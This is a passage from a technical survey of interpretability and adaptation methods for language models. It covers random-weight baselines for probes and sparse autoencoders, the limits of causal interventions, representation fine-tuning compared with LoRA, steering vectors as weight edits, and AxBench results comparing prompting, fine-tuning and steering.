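Random layers also preserve much of the format. In the earlier example, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3), "jump" is (0.6, 1.8) and "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). If a random layer turns every vector (x, y) into (x + y, 2y − x), "dogs" becomes (1.7, −2.6), "jump" becomes (2.4, 3.0), and "dogs jump" becomes (4.1, 0.4), which is still their sum. The directions have changed, but a probe can learn the new ones just as easily. Real layers aren't purely linear, but a transformer also adds each layer's output to the vector it received, so the original word vectors remain part of the total. A sentiment probe can then just learn to treat "terrible" as negative.

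### Explanations as statistical estimates

The obvious remedy is to compare a trained network with random versions of itself instead of with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for this. If a researcher repeats the analysis on B random networks, and n of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is about 0.01. Even 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

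In one test, sentiment probes did better than chance at every layer of the real BERT, but they weren't statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 BERTs with random weights. The gap widened in later layers, so this isn't evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Part-of-speech probes on the real BERT beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

The third test repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's search for a world map, using the much smaller Pythia 160M. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in places' locations. After the researchers randomised every layer but kept the trained word vectors, the last layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the last layer, but much of the apparent map was already in the word vectors.

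More broadly, the paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is and whether other explanations fit equally well.

Such ties can persist however much data there is. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Switching off B doesn't change the output, which suggests that only A matters, but switching off A instead gives the same result and suggests that only B matters. These explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. A researcher can rule out both by keeping the input at 0 and setting one neuron at a time to 1. The output becomes 1 in each case, so both neurons can affect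 it.

The paper acknowledges that researchers using its proposal can still choose questions that suit a favourite explanation, but the proposal makes that choice visible. It is meant for testing hypotheses, not for the exploratory work that produces them.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

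- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained word vectors and output matrix kept
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

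Random weights barely lowered the scores, but the inconsistent word vectors in the version with noise ruined them, so the SAEs on random models were probably detecting individual words. One such feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automated description was of people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues found that entropy did separate trained models from random ones. They used it to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, while in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, since features from the version with noise had it too.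 But only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, which fits an earlier finding on one-layer transformers by Bricken and colleagues, cited by Heap and colleagues. The result therefore casts doubt on average description scores, but it does not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

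Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their best baseline started with random feature directions and kept each one close to its starting value during training. It scored close to ordinary SAEs on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on classification with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

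This baseline is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training could therefore still change the directions substantially. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAE accounted for only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and its score for editing facts fell to about 0.6.

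In one comparison, completely frozen directions classified as well as learned ones, with both scoring 0.70. An SAE with tens of thousands of features will have some that correlate with almost any concept, so finding such a feature is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions, like descriptions, can succeed on networks that have learned nothing, even though such networks have no useful behaviour to explain.

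Distributed alignment search rotates an activation, swaps some of the resulting numbers between two runs, and rotates back. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function φ. A small example shows what this allows. Suppose a layer merely copies two inputs, a and b, each of which is 1 or −1, and a researcher suspects that it represents whether they match. The function

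φ(a, b) = (ab, b)

is invertible, and its first number is 1 if the inputs match and −1 if they don't. Take (1, 1) as the base and (1, −1) as the source. φ turns the source into (−1, −1). Putting its first number into the base gives (−1, 1), and undoing φ leaves (−1, 1), a pair that doesn't match. If later layers compare the two numbers, the output changes exactly as the researcher predicted, though this layer has compared nothing. The comparison took place inside φ.

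Sutter and colleagues proved that this generalises. Under certain assumptions, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a φ that matches the two perfectly. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations uniquely identify the input, as Nikolaou and colleagues found for transformers, and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. φ can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables from it and, after a swap, return an activation that produces the required output.

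In experiments, the researchers could learn φ even for networks that couldn't do the task. They used the problem of naming who receives something, as in the sentences about Mary and John, and looked for a variable that records the order of the names. For Pythia 410M, an eight-layer φ made nearly every swap succeed at every stage of training, even before training began, although the model started to solve the problem only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

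Restricting φ to rotations makes success informative because a rotation can only take weighted sums. It can't compute ab, just as a linear probe couldn't compute the colour of an Othello disc. If a rotation isolates a variable like this, an earlier part of the network must have done the comparison.

Restricting the search to rotations assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, so a successful search can't prove that networks generally store variables that way, and a search can miss variables stored differently. Sutter and colleagues say that they can't formally justify preferring rotations. In their experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may perform part of the computation attributed to the network.

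Testing on new data can provide a separate check. A learned φ failed on names that hadn't appeared in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect φ exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

### The same output from different insides

Two trained networks can also behave identically but differ greatly internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so plotting a neuron's activation at every position shows everything that neuron does.

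One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

The bred network and its trained copy represent the picture differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it splits a single concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

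The copy's concepts may lie along directions that combine several neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead of individual neurons, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the bred network still changed in sensible ways. These results make it less likely that the copy has concepts along combined directions, but they don't cover every possible direction.

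Concluding that language models are fractured too is a much bigger step. The copy had to memorise only a single picture, so training put little pressure on it to reuse anything, while a language model must handle a vast range of text. Breeding may also have favoured networks in which small changes produced attractive pictures. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. One of their examples is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. This is compatible with separate mechanisms for counting different things, but the example shows only the model's outputs, and the model is old.

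The skulls show that good performance isn't enough to infer a tidy internal concept. They also suggest a test. If a model has a single concept of number, a direction found using examples about pencils should also work for examples about chickens. Sakata and colleagues' directions for "part of" often failed to change answers in a different domain. This might be because the concept is fractured, though their method could also be responsible.

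### Controls for a convincing claim

A claim that activations encode a particular concept is much more convincing if it survives the following checks:

1. **Random networks.** The researcher repeats the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights, including some that keep the trained word vectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) does this for a method that looks for 175 features in the individual dimensions of activations. It found none of them in random versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word vectors, though it used only one random version of each model.

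2. **A random version of the tool.** For a probe, this could be a control task with random labels, and for an SAE, random directions. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a statistical trace of fine-tuning that was as strong with a random set of directions as with a trained SAE. The trace may well be real, but it is no evidence that the SAE's features mean anything.

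3. **A score that depends on the claim.** *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a popular score for the similarity of two models' activations. Researchers may use it to support a particular mapping from one model to the other, but randomly rotating the mapping ruined its predictions and left the score unchanged.

4. **Data that separates rival labels.** The test should include new words, names, languages and topics, and cases where the proposed concept and its likely substitutes come apart. Otherwise, a feature for the word "Stark" can pass as a feature for authority.

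5. **An intervention with a specific prediction.** Rejecting random features isn't enough. In a further experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labels each SAE feature with the next word that was most unusually common when the feature was active. This test rejected all 16 artificial features. The researchers then removed real features that had passed it and checked, on separate text, whether predictions of the labelled word suffered more than other predictions. They did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half lacked this support. Some of those may still be correct, since other parts of a model can compensate for a missing feature.

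6. **Rival explanations.** The researcher should give other explanations the same chance to fit the data, and report all those that fit about equally well. In the network with neurons A and B, the honest conclusion after switching off one neuron at a time is that either is enough, not that the one examined first does the work.

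## Representation fine-tuning and its relation to weight updates

Developers usually adapt a language model to a new task by training its weights further. *ReFT* trains edits to the activations instead, an approach known as representation fine-tuning. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Activations encode a lot of meaning, as probes and steering vectors show.
2. Researchers can change one concept in an activation by swapping part of it with the activation for another input, and the output changes accordingly.
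3. An edit is more powerful if it acts where the meaning is.
4. Editing activations may therefore be a more powerful way to adapt a model than updating its weights.

The paper presents the conclusion as a hypothesis to test. It leaves the third premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. The first two premises are only about activations, so they can't show that changing weights is worse than changing activations.

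### How LoReFT edits an activation

The paper's main method, LoReFT, modifies the formula for a swap, which takes the new value along R from a second input. Someone adapting a model to a task has no such input, so LoReFT computes the new value from the activation itself:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

As in a swap, the r rows of R are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. W has the same shape as R, and b is a list of r constants. Rh gives the activation's current values along the rows of R, and Wh + b gives the values that replace them.

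For example, if h = (3, 1, 2) and R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the value along R is 2.6. If training has produced W = (0, 0, 1) and b = 4, the new value is 2 + 4 = 6. The edit adds 3.4 times R, which gives (5.04, 3.72, 2). If the third number in h had been 5, the new value would have been 9. LoReFT can therefore change different inputs by different amounts, which a fixed steering vector can't.

The developer chooses some layers and a few positions at the beginning and end of the prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts R, W and b to make the correct answers in the training data more likely. After training, the model applies the edits only to those positions in the prompt. The edits affect the generated words indirectly, through attention.

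LLaMA-7B, the model in the paper's main comparisons, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The best settings edited every layer and used one set of parameters for all the edited positions in a layer. With r = 8, R and W have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each and b has 8, which makes 65,544 per layer and 2,097,408 in total, or the 0.031% of the model's parameters that the paper reports. LoRA, the most common method for training a small addition to the weights, used about 27 times as many parameters in the same comparison. However, developers can merge LoRA's additions into the weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, while LoReFT adds a small, fixed amount of computation to every prompt.

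### Better at common sense, worse at arithmetic

The paper compared the methods on eight commonsense tests, where the model only has to name the right option, and four arithmetic tests, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. DiReFT is a simplified version of LoReFT.

| Method, on LLaMA-7B | Parameters trained | Common sense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.826% | 74.7% | 46.9% |
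| DiReFT | 0.031% | 79.0% | 40.6% |
| LoReFT | 0.031% | 80.2% | 42.6% |

LoReFT beat LoRA on all eight commonsense tests. It had trained for longer than LoRA, but it still scored 79.5% with the same amount of training. Its lead over DoRA, an improved version of LoRA that scored 78.1%, was smaller, and about half of it came from a single test, HellaSwag. In a test of instruction following, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama-2 model adapted with LoReFT to those of a reference model 85.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning.

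On arithmetic, LoReFT did worse than LoRA, especially on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (26.0% against 37.5%). The paper suggests that edits to the prompt have less influence as the answer gets longer. The average gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.5 on the 13-billion-parameter model, so it might disappear in better models.

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that LoReFT still did worse than LoRA on newer models that were already good at maths. On three of the easier tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 84.8% without any adaptation, 85.2% with LoRA and 76.7% with LoReFT. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 92.8%, 92.7% and 85.4%. LoRA had little room to improve the scores, but LoReFT lowered them for both models.

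Liang and colleagues studied why editing activations makes models worse at maths, using a simpler method that rescales each number in an activation and adds a constant to it. They had the original model finish solutions that the adapted model had started, for 100 problems. The longer the adapted model's opening, the worse the original model did compared with starting from scratch, so the adapted model's solutions were going wrong early on.

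They also found that the edits disturbed the model's representation of numbers. A linear probe can read a number's value from the activations, and pushing activations along the probe's direction made the model add incorrectly. A push of 0.04 was enough to cause more than five errors in 1,000 additions, and more than 1,000 of the learned edits pushed harder than that. But only 21 errors, or 18.4% of the total, involved confused or forgotten numbers, so this disturbance explains at most some of the errors.

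To remedy this, they trained only on the openings of solutions, edited only the first tokens of the answer and limited the size of the edits. This raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.2%, slightly above LoRA. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) reports improvements from finding and editing the activations that matter most to the answer, instead of always editing the same positions.

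The two papers' explanations could both be right, though they seem to conflict. LoReFT edits only the prompt, so the edits' influence may fade over a long answer, while the method that Liang and colleagues diagnosed keeps editing as the model writes, so its errors may accumulate. In either case, arithmetic is an awkward example for the argument from meaning. The activations did encode numbers in a readable form, and training damaged that encoding because the method took no account of it.

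### Whether meaning explains the successes

LoReFT takes its formula from distributed alignment search but omits the named variable and the prediction of how the output should change with it. Gradient descent finds whatever values of R, W and b improve the answers, and nobody has to know what the directions stand for. The method could work equally well on activations that contained no nameable concepts, as long as later layers responded to the edits, so a high score is not evidence for the third premise.

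The results for DiReFT also suggest that the link to interpretability contributes little. Its formula is

h ← h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT doesn't require the rows of its matrices to be perpendicular, and it adds a new value without subtracting the old one, so it no longer swaps them. The paper describes it as similar to LoRA applied directly to activations. It still beat LoRA by 4.3 points on commonsense tasks, compared with 5.5 for LoReFT.

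*ReFT* acknowledges that its edits may work by creating new causal pathways or changing the strength of existing ones. An appendix reports that a single learned vector can memorise a codebook with 256 entries. If the entries are arbitrary, the vector must supply information that the model's activations didn't already contain.

A more direct test compares two edits of the same form, one derived from a known concept and the other from gradient descent. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did this for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or repeating only the last word of the input. For each behaviour, they derived vectors in three standard ways, including difference-in-means, and also trained constant vectors on examples of the behaviour. Averaged over 18 language models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 for producing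 the behaviour, while the best of the derived vectors scored 0.17.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a two-choice personality test. Gemma 2 9B gave the target answer 50% of the time without steering, 53% with a difference-in-means vector, and 97% with a vector trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Training the weights instead gave 100%. The trained vectors may still work through concepts the model has. But a developer who starts from those concepts currently gets a much weaker edit than one who ignores them, the opposite of what the argument from meaning would lead us to expect.

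The argument has nonetheless spread to other fields. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applies LoReFT's formula to image classifiers that learn tasks in sequence and tend to forget the earlier ones. The paper describes weight-based methods as black boxes and its own method as explicit and interpretable, although that method also learns R, W and b by gradient descent.

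They also argue that their method should reduce forgetting because the size of each edit can't exceed the length of We + b − Re, where e is the image model's activation. But if R's rows are perpendicular and of length 1, the edit's size always equals that length, so the bound doesn't limit the edit unless something else keeps W and b small. The method had the highest final accuracy on six of seven benchmarks that kept adding new categories, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't support this explanation.

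### When an activation edit is a weight edit

The numbers in R, W and b stay the same for every input once training ends, so they are weights in all but name. If a model applied LoReFT at every position, the edit would be

h ← (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. This is the same as inserting one more matrix and one more list of constants into the network. *ReFT* more or less accepts this, because it classes a related method that edits every position as an adapter, which is a weight-based method. What sets LoReFT apart, according to the paper, is that it edits only some positions. That is a real difference, but it has little to do with whether meaning resides in activations or in weights.

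The two kinds of edit coincide exactly when the edit is a constant vector. An MLP finishes by computing W_out m + c, where m is the list of neuron values and c is a list of constants called the bias. Adding a steering vector k to the result gives

(W_out m + c) + k = W_out m + (c + k)

so the engineer could equally well have added k to the bias. This requires k to be the same at every position and on every run, so a vector that the model adds only to the last token of the prompt is not equivalent to a new bias. Many language models have no biases, including 13 of the 18 that Gröger and colleagues tested, but an engineer could add one.

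The location of the change also matters. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that bias-training methods usually change biases before the layer adds its output to the residual stream, while steering vectors are usually added afterwards, so training can proceed differently. For the MLP's last bias, the order doesn't affect the activations unless the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it. But changing a bias inside the attention part has an effect that depends on the input, because the MLP then processes the change together with the rest of the activation.

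Xu and colleagues use a single formula for weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors:

new activation = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here W and b are the weight matrix and bias of an ordinary layer, ΔW and Δb are the changes to them, and m₁ and m₂ scale those changes. An ordinary weight edit can change both W and b. LoRA restricts ΔW to a product of two thin matrices, and a steering vector changes only b. All three methods add a vector to the activation that the next layer receives. A steering vector adds the same vector for every input, while the other two can add a different one for each input.

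They then measured whether the three kinds of edit have similar side effects. For each prompt, they wrote one answer that shows the target trait and a matching one that shows its opposite. They define preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds that the model gives either answer rather than something else. For example, if the answers' probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, preference is ln(0.08/0.02) = 1.4 and utility is ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.2. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.2 and utility stays the same. If it changes them to 0.009 and 0.001, preference also rises to 2.2, but utility falls to −4.6 because the model now nearly always produces something else.

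All three kinds of edit gave curves of similar shape. Preference rose steadily with the strength of the edit and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The weight edits changed only one matrix in one layer, so the similarity may not extend to full fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues propose that strong edits push activations out of the region where they normally lie, and later layers then can't process them properly. Curves based on this idea fit the measurements closely, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so its close fit is weak support for the explanation.

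### Small edits to activations and weights

Most weight updates do more than change a bias, since what they add depends on the input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely an activation edit can imitate such an update if both are small. They considered the MLPs of newer models, whose neurons have two sets of reading weights, U and V. The neuron values are

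m = g(Uh) ⊙ (Vh)

and the output is W_out m. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. A small change Δh to the input changes the output by approximately

W_out [ (g′(Uh) ⊙ Vh) ⊙ (U Δh) + g(Uh) ⊙ (V Δh) ]

where g′ is the slope of g. Small changes to the three weight matrices change the output by approximately

W_out [ (g′(Uh) ⊙ Vh) ⊙ (ΔU h) + g(Uh) ⊙ (ΔV h) ] + ΔW_out m

The expressions in brackets have the same form, with ΔU h in place of U Δh and ΔV h in place of V Δh. The last term, ΔW_out m, has no counterpart in the first formula. For example, if W_out writes only to the first number in the residual stream, changing the MLP's input cannot make it write to the second, but changing W_out can. An edit to the MLP's output could supply the missing term.

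Both formulas are first-order, so they leave out products of small changes. Suppose a network computes w × h², with w = 1 and h = 2, so the output is 4.

| Weight edit | Output | Matching activation edit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| w from 1 to 1.1 | 4.4 | h from 2 to 2.1 | 4.41 |
| w from 1 to 2 | 8 | h from 2 to 3 | 9 |

According to the first-order formula, raising h by 0.1 should have the same effect as raising w by 0.1, and the two effects are nearly equal. When the changes are ten times as large, the outputs clearly differ. The change in h needed to match a given change in w also depends on the input. If h were 4, it would have to rise by 0.2 to match a rise of 0.1 in w.

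This result is easy to overstate, because an activation edit of unlimited complexity can match any fine-tuned model exactly by adding the difference between that model's activation and the original model's. Adila and colleagues use this ideal edit as a theoretical target. The practical question is whether a simple edit with few parameters gets close to it.

Their analysis suggests making the edit after each layer has added its results to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's total output, so an edit to the MLP alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes. After every layer, they used edits of the form h ← h + BAh, where A and B are thin matrices like those in LoRA.

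Averaged over six benchmarks, these edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on four models, while training at most about 0.04% as many parameters. Gains and losses on individual benchmarks cancel out in these averages. On Llama 3.2 1B, where the average shortfall was 0.2 points, the edits were 2.0 points worse than full fine-tuning on one benchmark and 1.9 points better on another.

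The comparison with LoRA was mixed. LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning by 2.2 and 1.7 points on the two smallest models. But on Qwen3 4B, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points, while the activation edits were 0.9 points below it. *ReFT*'s method did worse than both, even when it edited every layer, with a shortfall ranging from 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B to 10.9 on Gemma 3 1B.

The new edits also did well in reinforcement learning, where a small reasoning model reached 84.7% on GSM8K with them and 81.5% with LoRA. So methods that edit activations don't have to be poor at arithmetic, although LoReFT is.

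### Functions that need both kinds of edit

Adila and colleagues also describe a case in which neither kind of edit can replace the other. A layer adds its result to its input and computes x + ReLU(x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A weight edit can scale the ReLU term, giving x + a·ReLU(x). An activation edit after the layer can only scale the total, giving b·(x + ReLU(x)). If the desired output is |x|, the size of x without its sign, neither edit alone can produce it.

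| Input | Desired output | Original | Weight edit | Activation edit | Both, with a = −2 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + a | 2b | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −b | 1 |

The weight edit can't change the output for −1, because the ReLU is zero there. The activation edit always produces outputs of opposite sign for the two inputs. Together, the two edits produce the right answer for both inputs.

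This example depends on the layer having only one neuron. With a second neuron that computes ReLU(−x), a weight edit would be enough, since x + 2·ReLU(−x) is also 1 for both inputs. An activation edit could also treat x and the neuron's output separately if they lay along different directions. A large model has many neurons and many dimensions, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether combining the two edits helps in practice.

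When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and activation edits at the same time, the combination was often no better than one of them alone. Both methods begin by correcting the model's largest errors, so they learn much the same thing. They therefore restricted the activation edits to directions perpendicular to those that LoRA writes to, a method they call joint adaptation. They report that it beats either method alone by up to 3.8 points.

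That figure seems to come from Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where joint adaptation scored 88.5% and LoRA 84.7%. But joint adaptation trained considerably more parameters. A larger LoRA, with slightly more parameters than joint adaptation, scored 88.4%, and full fine-tuning scored 88.2%. Over all nine pairs of models and benchmarks, joint adaptation beat the larger LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times, once by 5 points. The results suggest that the perpendicular constraint is useful when the methods are combined, but they are not good evidence that combining them is better than using the same number of parameters for weight updates alone.

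### How much of fine-tuning is a constant shift

A weight update can change activations differently for each input, but it may not need to. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provided early evidence of this in models that draw conclusions their fine-tuning data only implied. The researchers reduced what a trained LoRA added to the activations to a single constant vector. In early layers, this vector worked as well as the LoRA on one of the tasks, though its results varied more and it generalised less well.

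Gröger and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale by splitting what a LoRA adds into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies by input. For example, if a LoRA adds (3, 1) for one input and (3, −1) for another, the average is (3, 0) and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the average accounts for 90% of the squared length. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the average accounted for 83% of the squared length of the resulting changes in activations. The changes for individual inputs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 with the average.

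A LoRA with random weights gave a cosine of 0.84, so this result is less remarkable than it looks. Activations for different inputs presumably have a lot in common, so almost any matrix will add something similar to all of them. The effect on performance is better evidence. When the researchers replaced everything the LoRA added with its average, the model kept 85% of the improvement. When they removed the average instead, it kept 61%, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The average is therefore sufficient for most of the improvement, but not clearly necessary.

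They then trained one constant vector per layer from scratch. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the constant vectors had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA had 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, probably because the training procedure didn't suit it. The LoRA's average and the separately trained vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

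A constant vector can help with many different inputs because its effect on later layers depends on the input. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 3), which is 0 when x is 1 or 2. Adding 1.5 to x leaves the output at 0 in the first case but raises it to 0.5 in the second.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) give an example of this from image generators in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They studied six models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as writing requested words in a picture. They added vectors to the original models, using the same vectors for every prompt, and trained them so that the original models would imitate the improved versions. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement. Since they contain no information about which words the user requested, the original model must have supplied that information.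 The researchers found that the vectors act mainly through what the image part of the network reads from the text part. Blocking that route removed most of the benefit, both for the vectors and for the models that reinforcement learning had changed.

Here too, the vectors had to be trained. Meral and colleagues also tried using the average difference between the improved and original models' activations, but for writing words this recovered only 21.5% of the improvement, while the trained vectors recovered 94.4%. Almost all of the trained vectors' benefit came from their component perpendicular to the average difference.

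*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning nearly match full training on maths problems for most of the models tested. In a few cases the vectors fell noticeably short, and LoRA usually closed the gap. The paper suggests that a steering vector can only amplify abilities a model already has.

Constant vectors can also store new information. Gröger and colleagues trained models on a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, neither of which the models could have learned beforehand, and constant vectors did as well as LoRA on both. So a constant vector's success shows that the model already had an ability only if the vector also works on inputs that weren't in its training data.

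Weight edits can do more than constant vectors when the model lacks the underlying ability. Gröger and colleagues took versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its original training and tried to make each one answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA succeeded with at least 40 and constant vectors with only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors succeeded with at least 38. By then the model had learned enough about these writing systems that adding a constant vector was sufficient, while the earlier version needed changes that depended on the input.

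## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The comparisons between LoReFT and LoRA don't include prompting, the easiest way to change what a language model does. If a developer wants every answer to mention baseball, a sentence in the prompt may be enough. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and the main kinds of steering on the same tasks, and prompting clearly performed best.

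### How AxBench scores a method

AxBench uses 500 concepts taken from automated labels for SAE features. Each concept has 72 responses that express it, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 ordinary ones. Most of the methods learn from these examples. For each concept, AxBench then uses each method to bring the concept into Gemma 2 2B's and Gemma 2 9B's answers to ten general instructions.

A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), responds to the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

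score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction is to explain how to boil an egg. A fluent explanation with one forced remark about baseball might get 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A fluent essay on baseball that never mentions eggs gets 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model talk only about the concept.

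For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other half. They also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods detect the concept in existing text. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
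|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

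The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Prompting's lead comes from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.7. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions.

### Good detectors that steer badly

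Linear probes and difference-in-means were among the best detectors, but adding their directions to the activations had little useful effect. The two SAE rows also show that better detection need not improve steering, and they leave less room for other explanations. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

A fitted probe may steer badly because the vector used to detect a concept can differ from the one that represents it. This can't be the whole explanation, since difference-in-means doesn't fit a classifier and still scored only 0.239.

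Detection was also an easier task, because recognizing that a text is about baseball is much simpler than working baseball into an explanation of how to boil an egg. Counting words was enough for an AUC of 0.914, even though the test included texts that used related words in a different sense.

### Directions chosen by training

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single direction w for both tasks. Its detection score for an activation h is ReLU(h·w). During training, the model multiplies w by the average of the k highest detection scores in a text and adds the result to every activation in that text. If k is 3 and the highest scores are 6, 5 and 4, it adds 5w to each activation. Gradient descent adjusts w to make the example responses more likely, with a penalty on the detection scores outside the top k. After training, the user sets the steering strength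 by hand.

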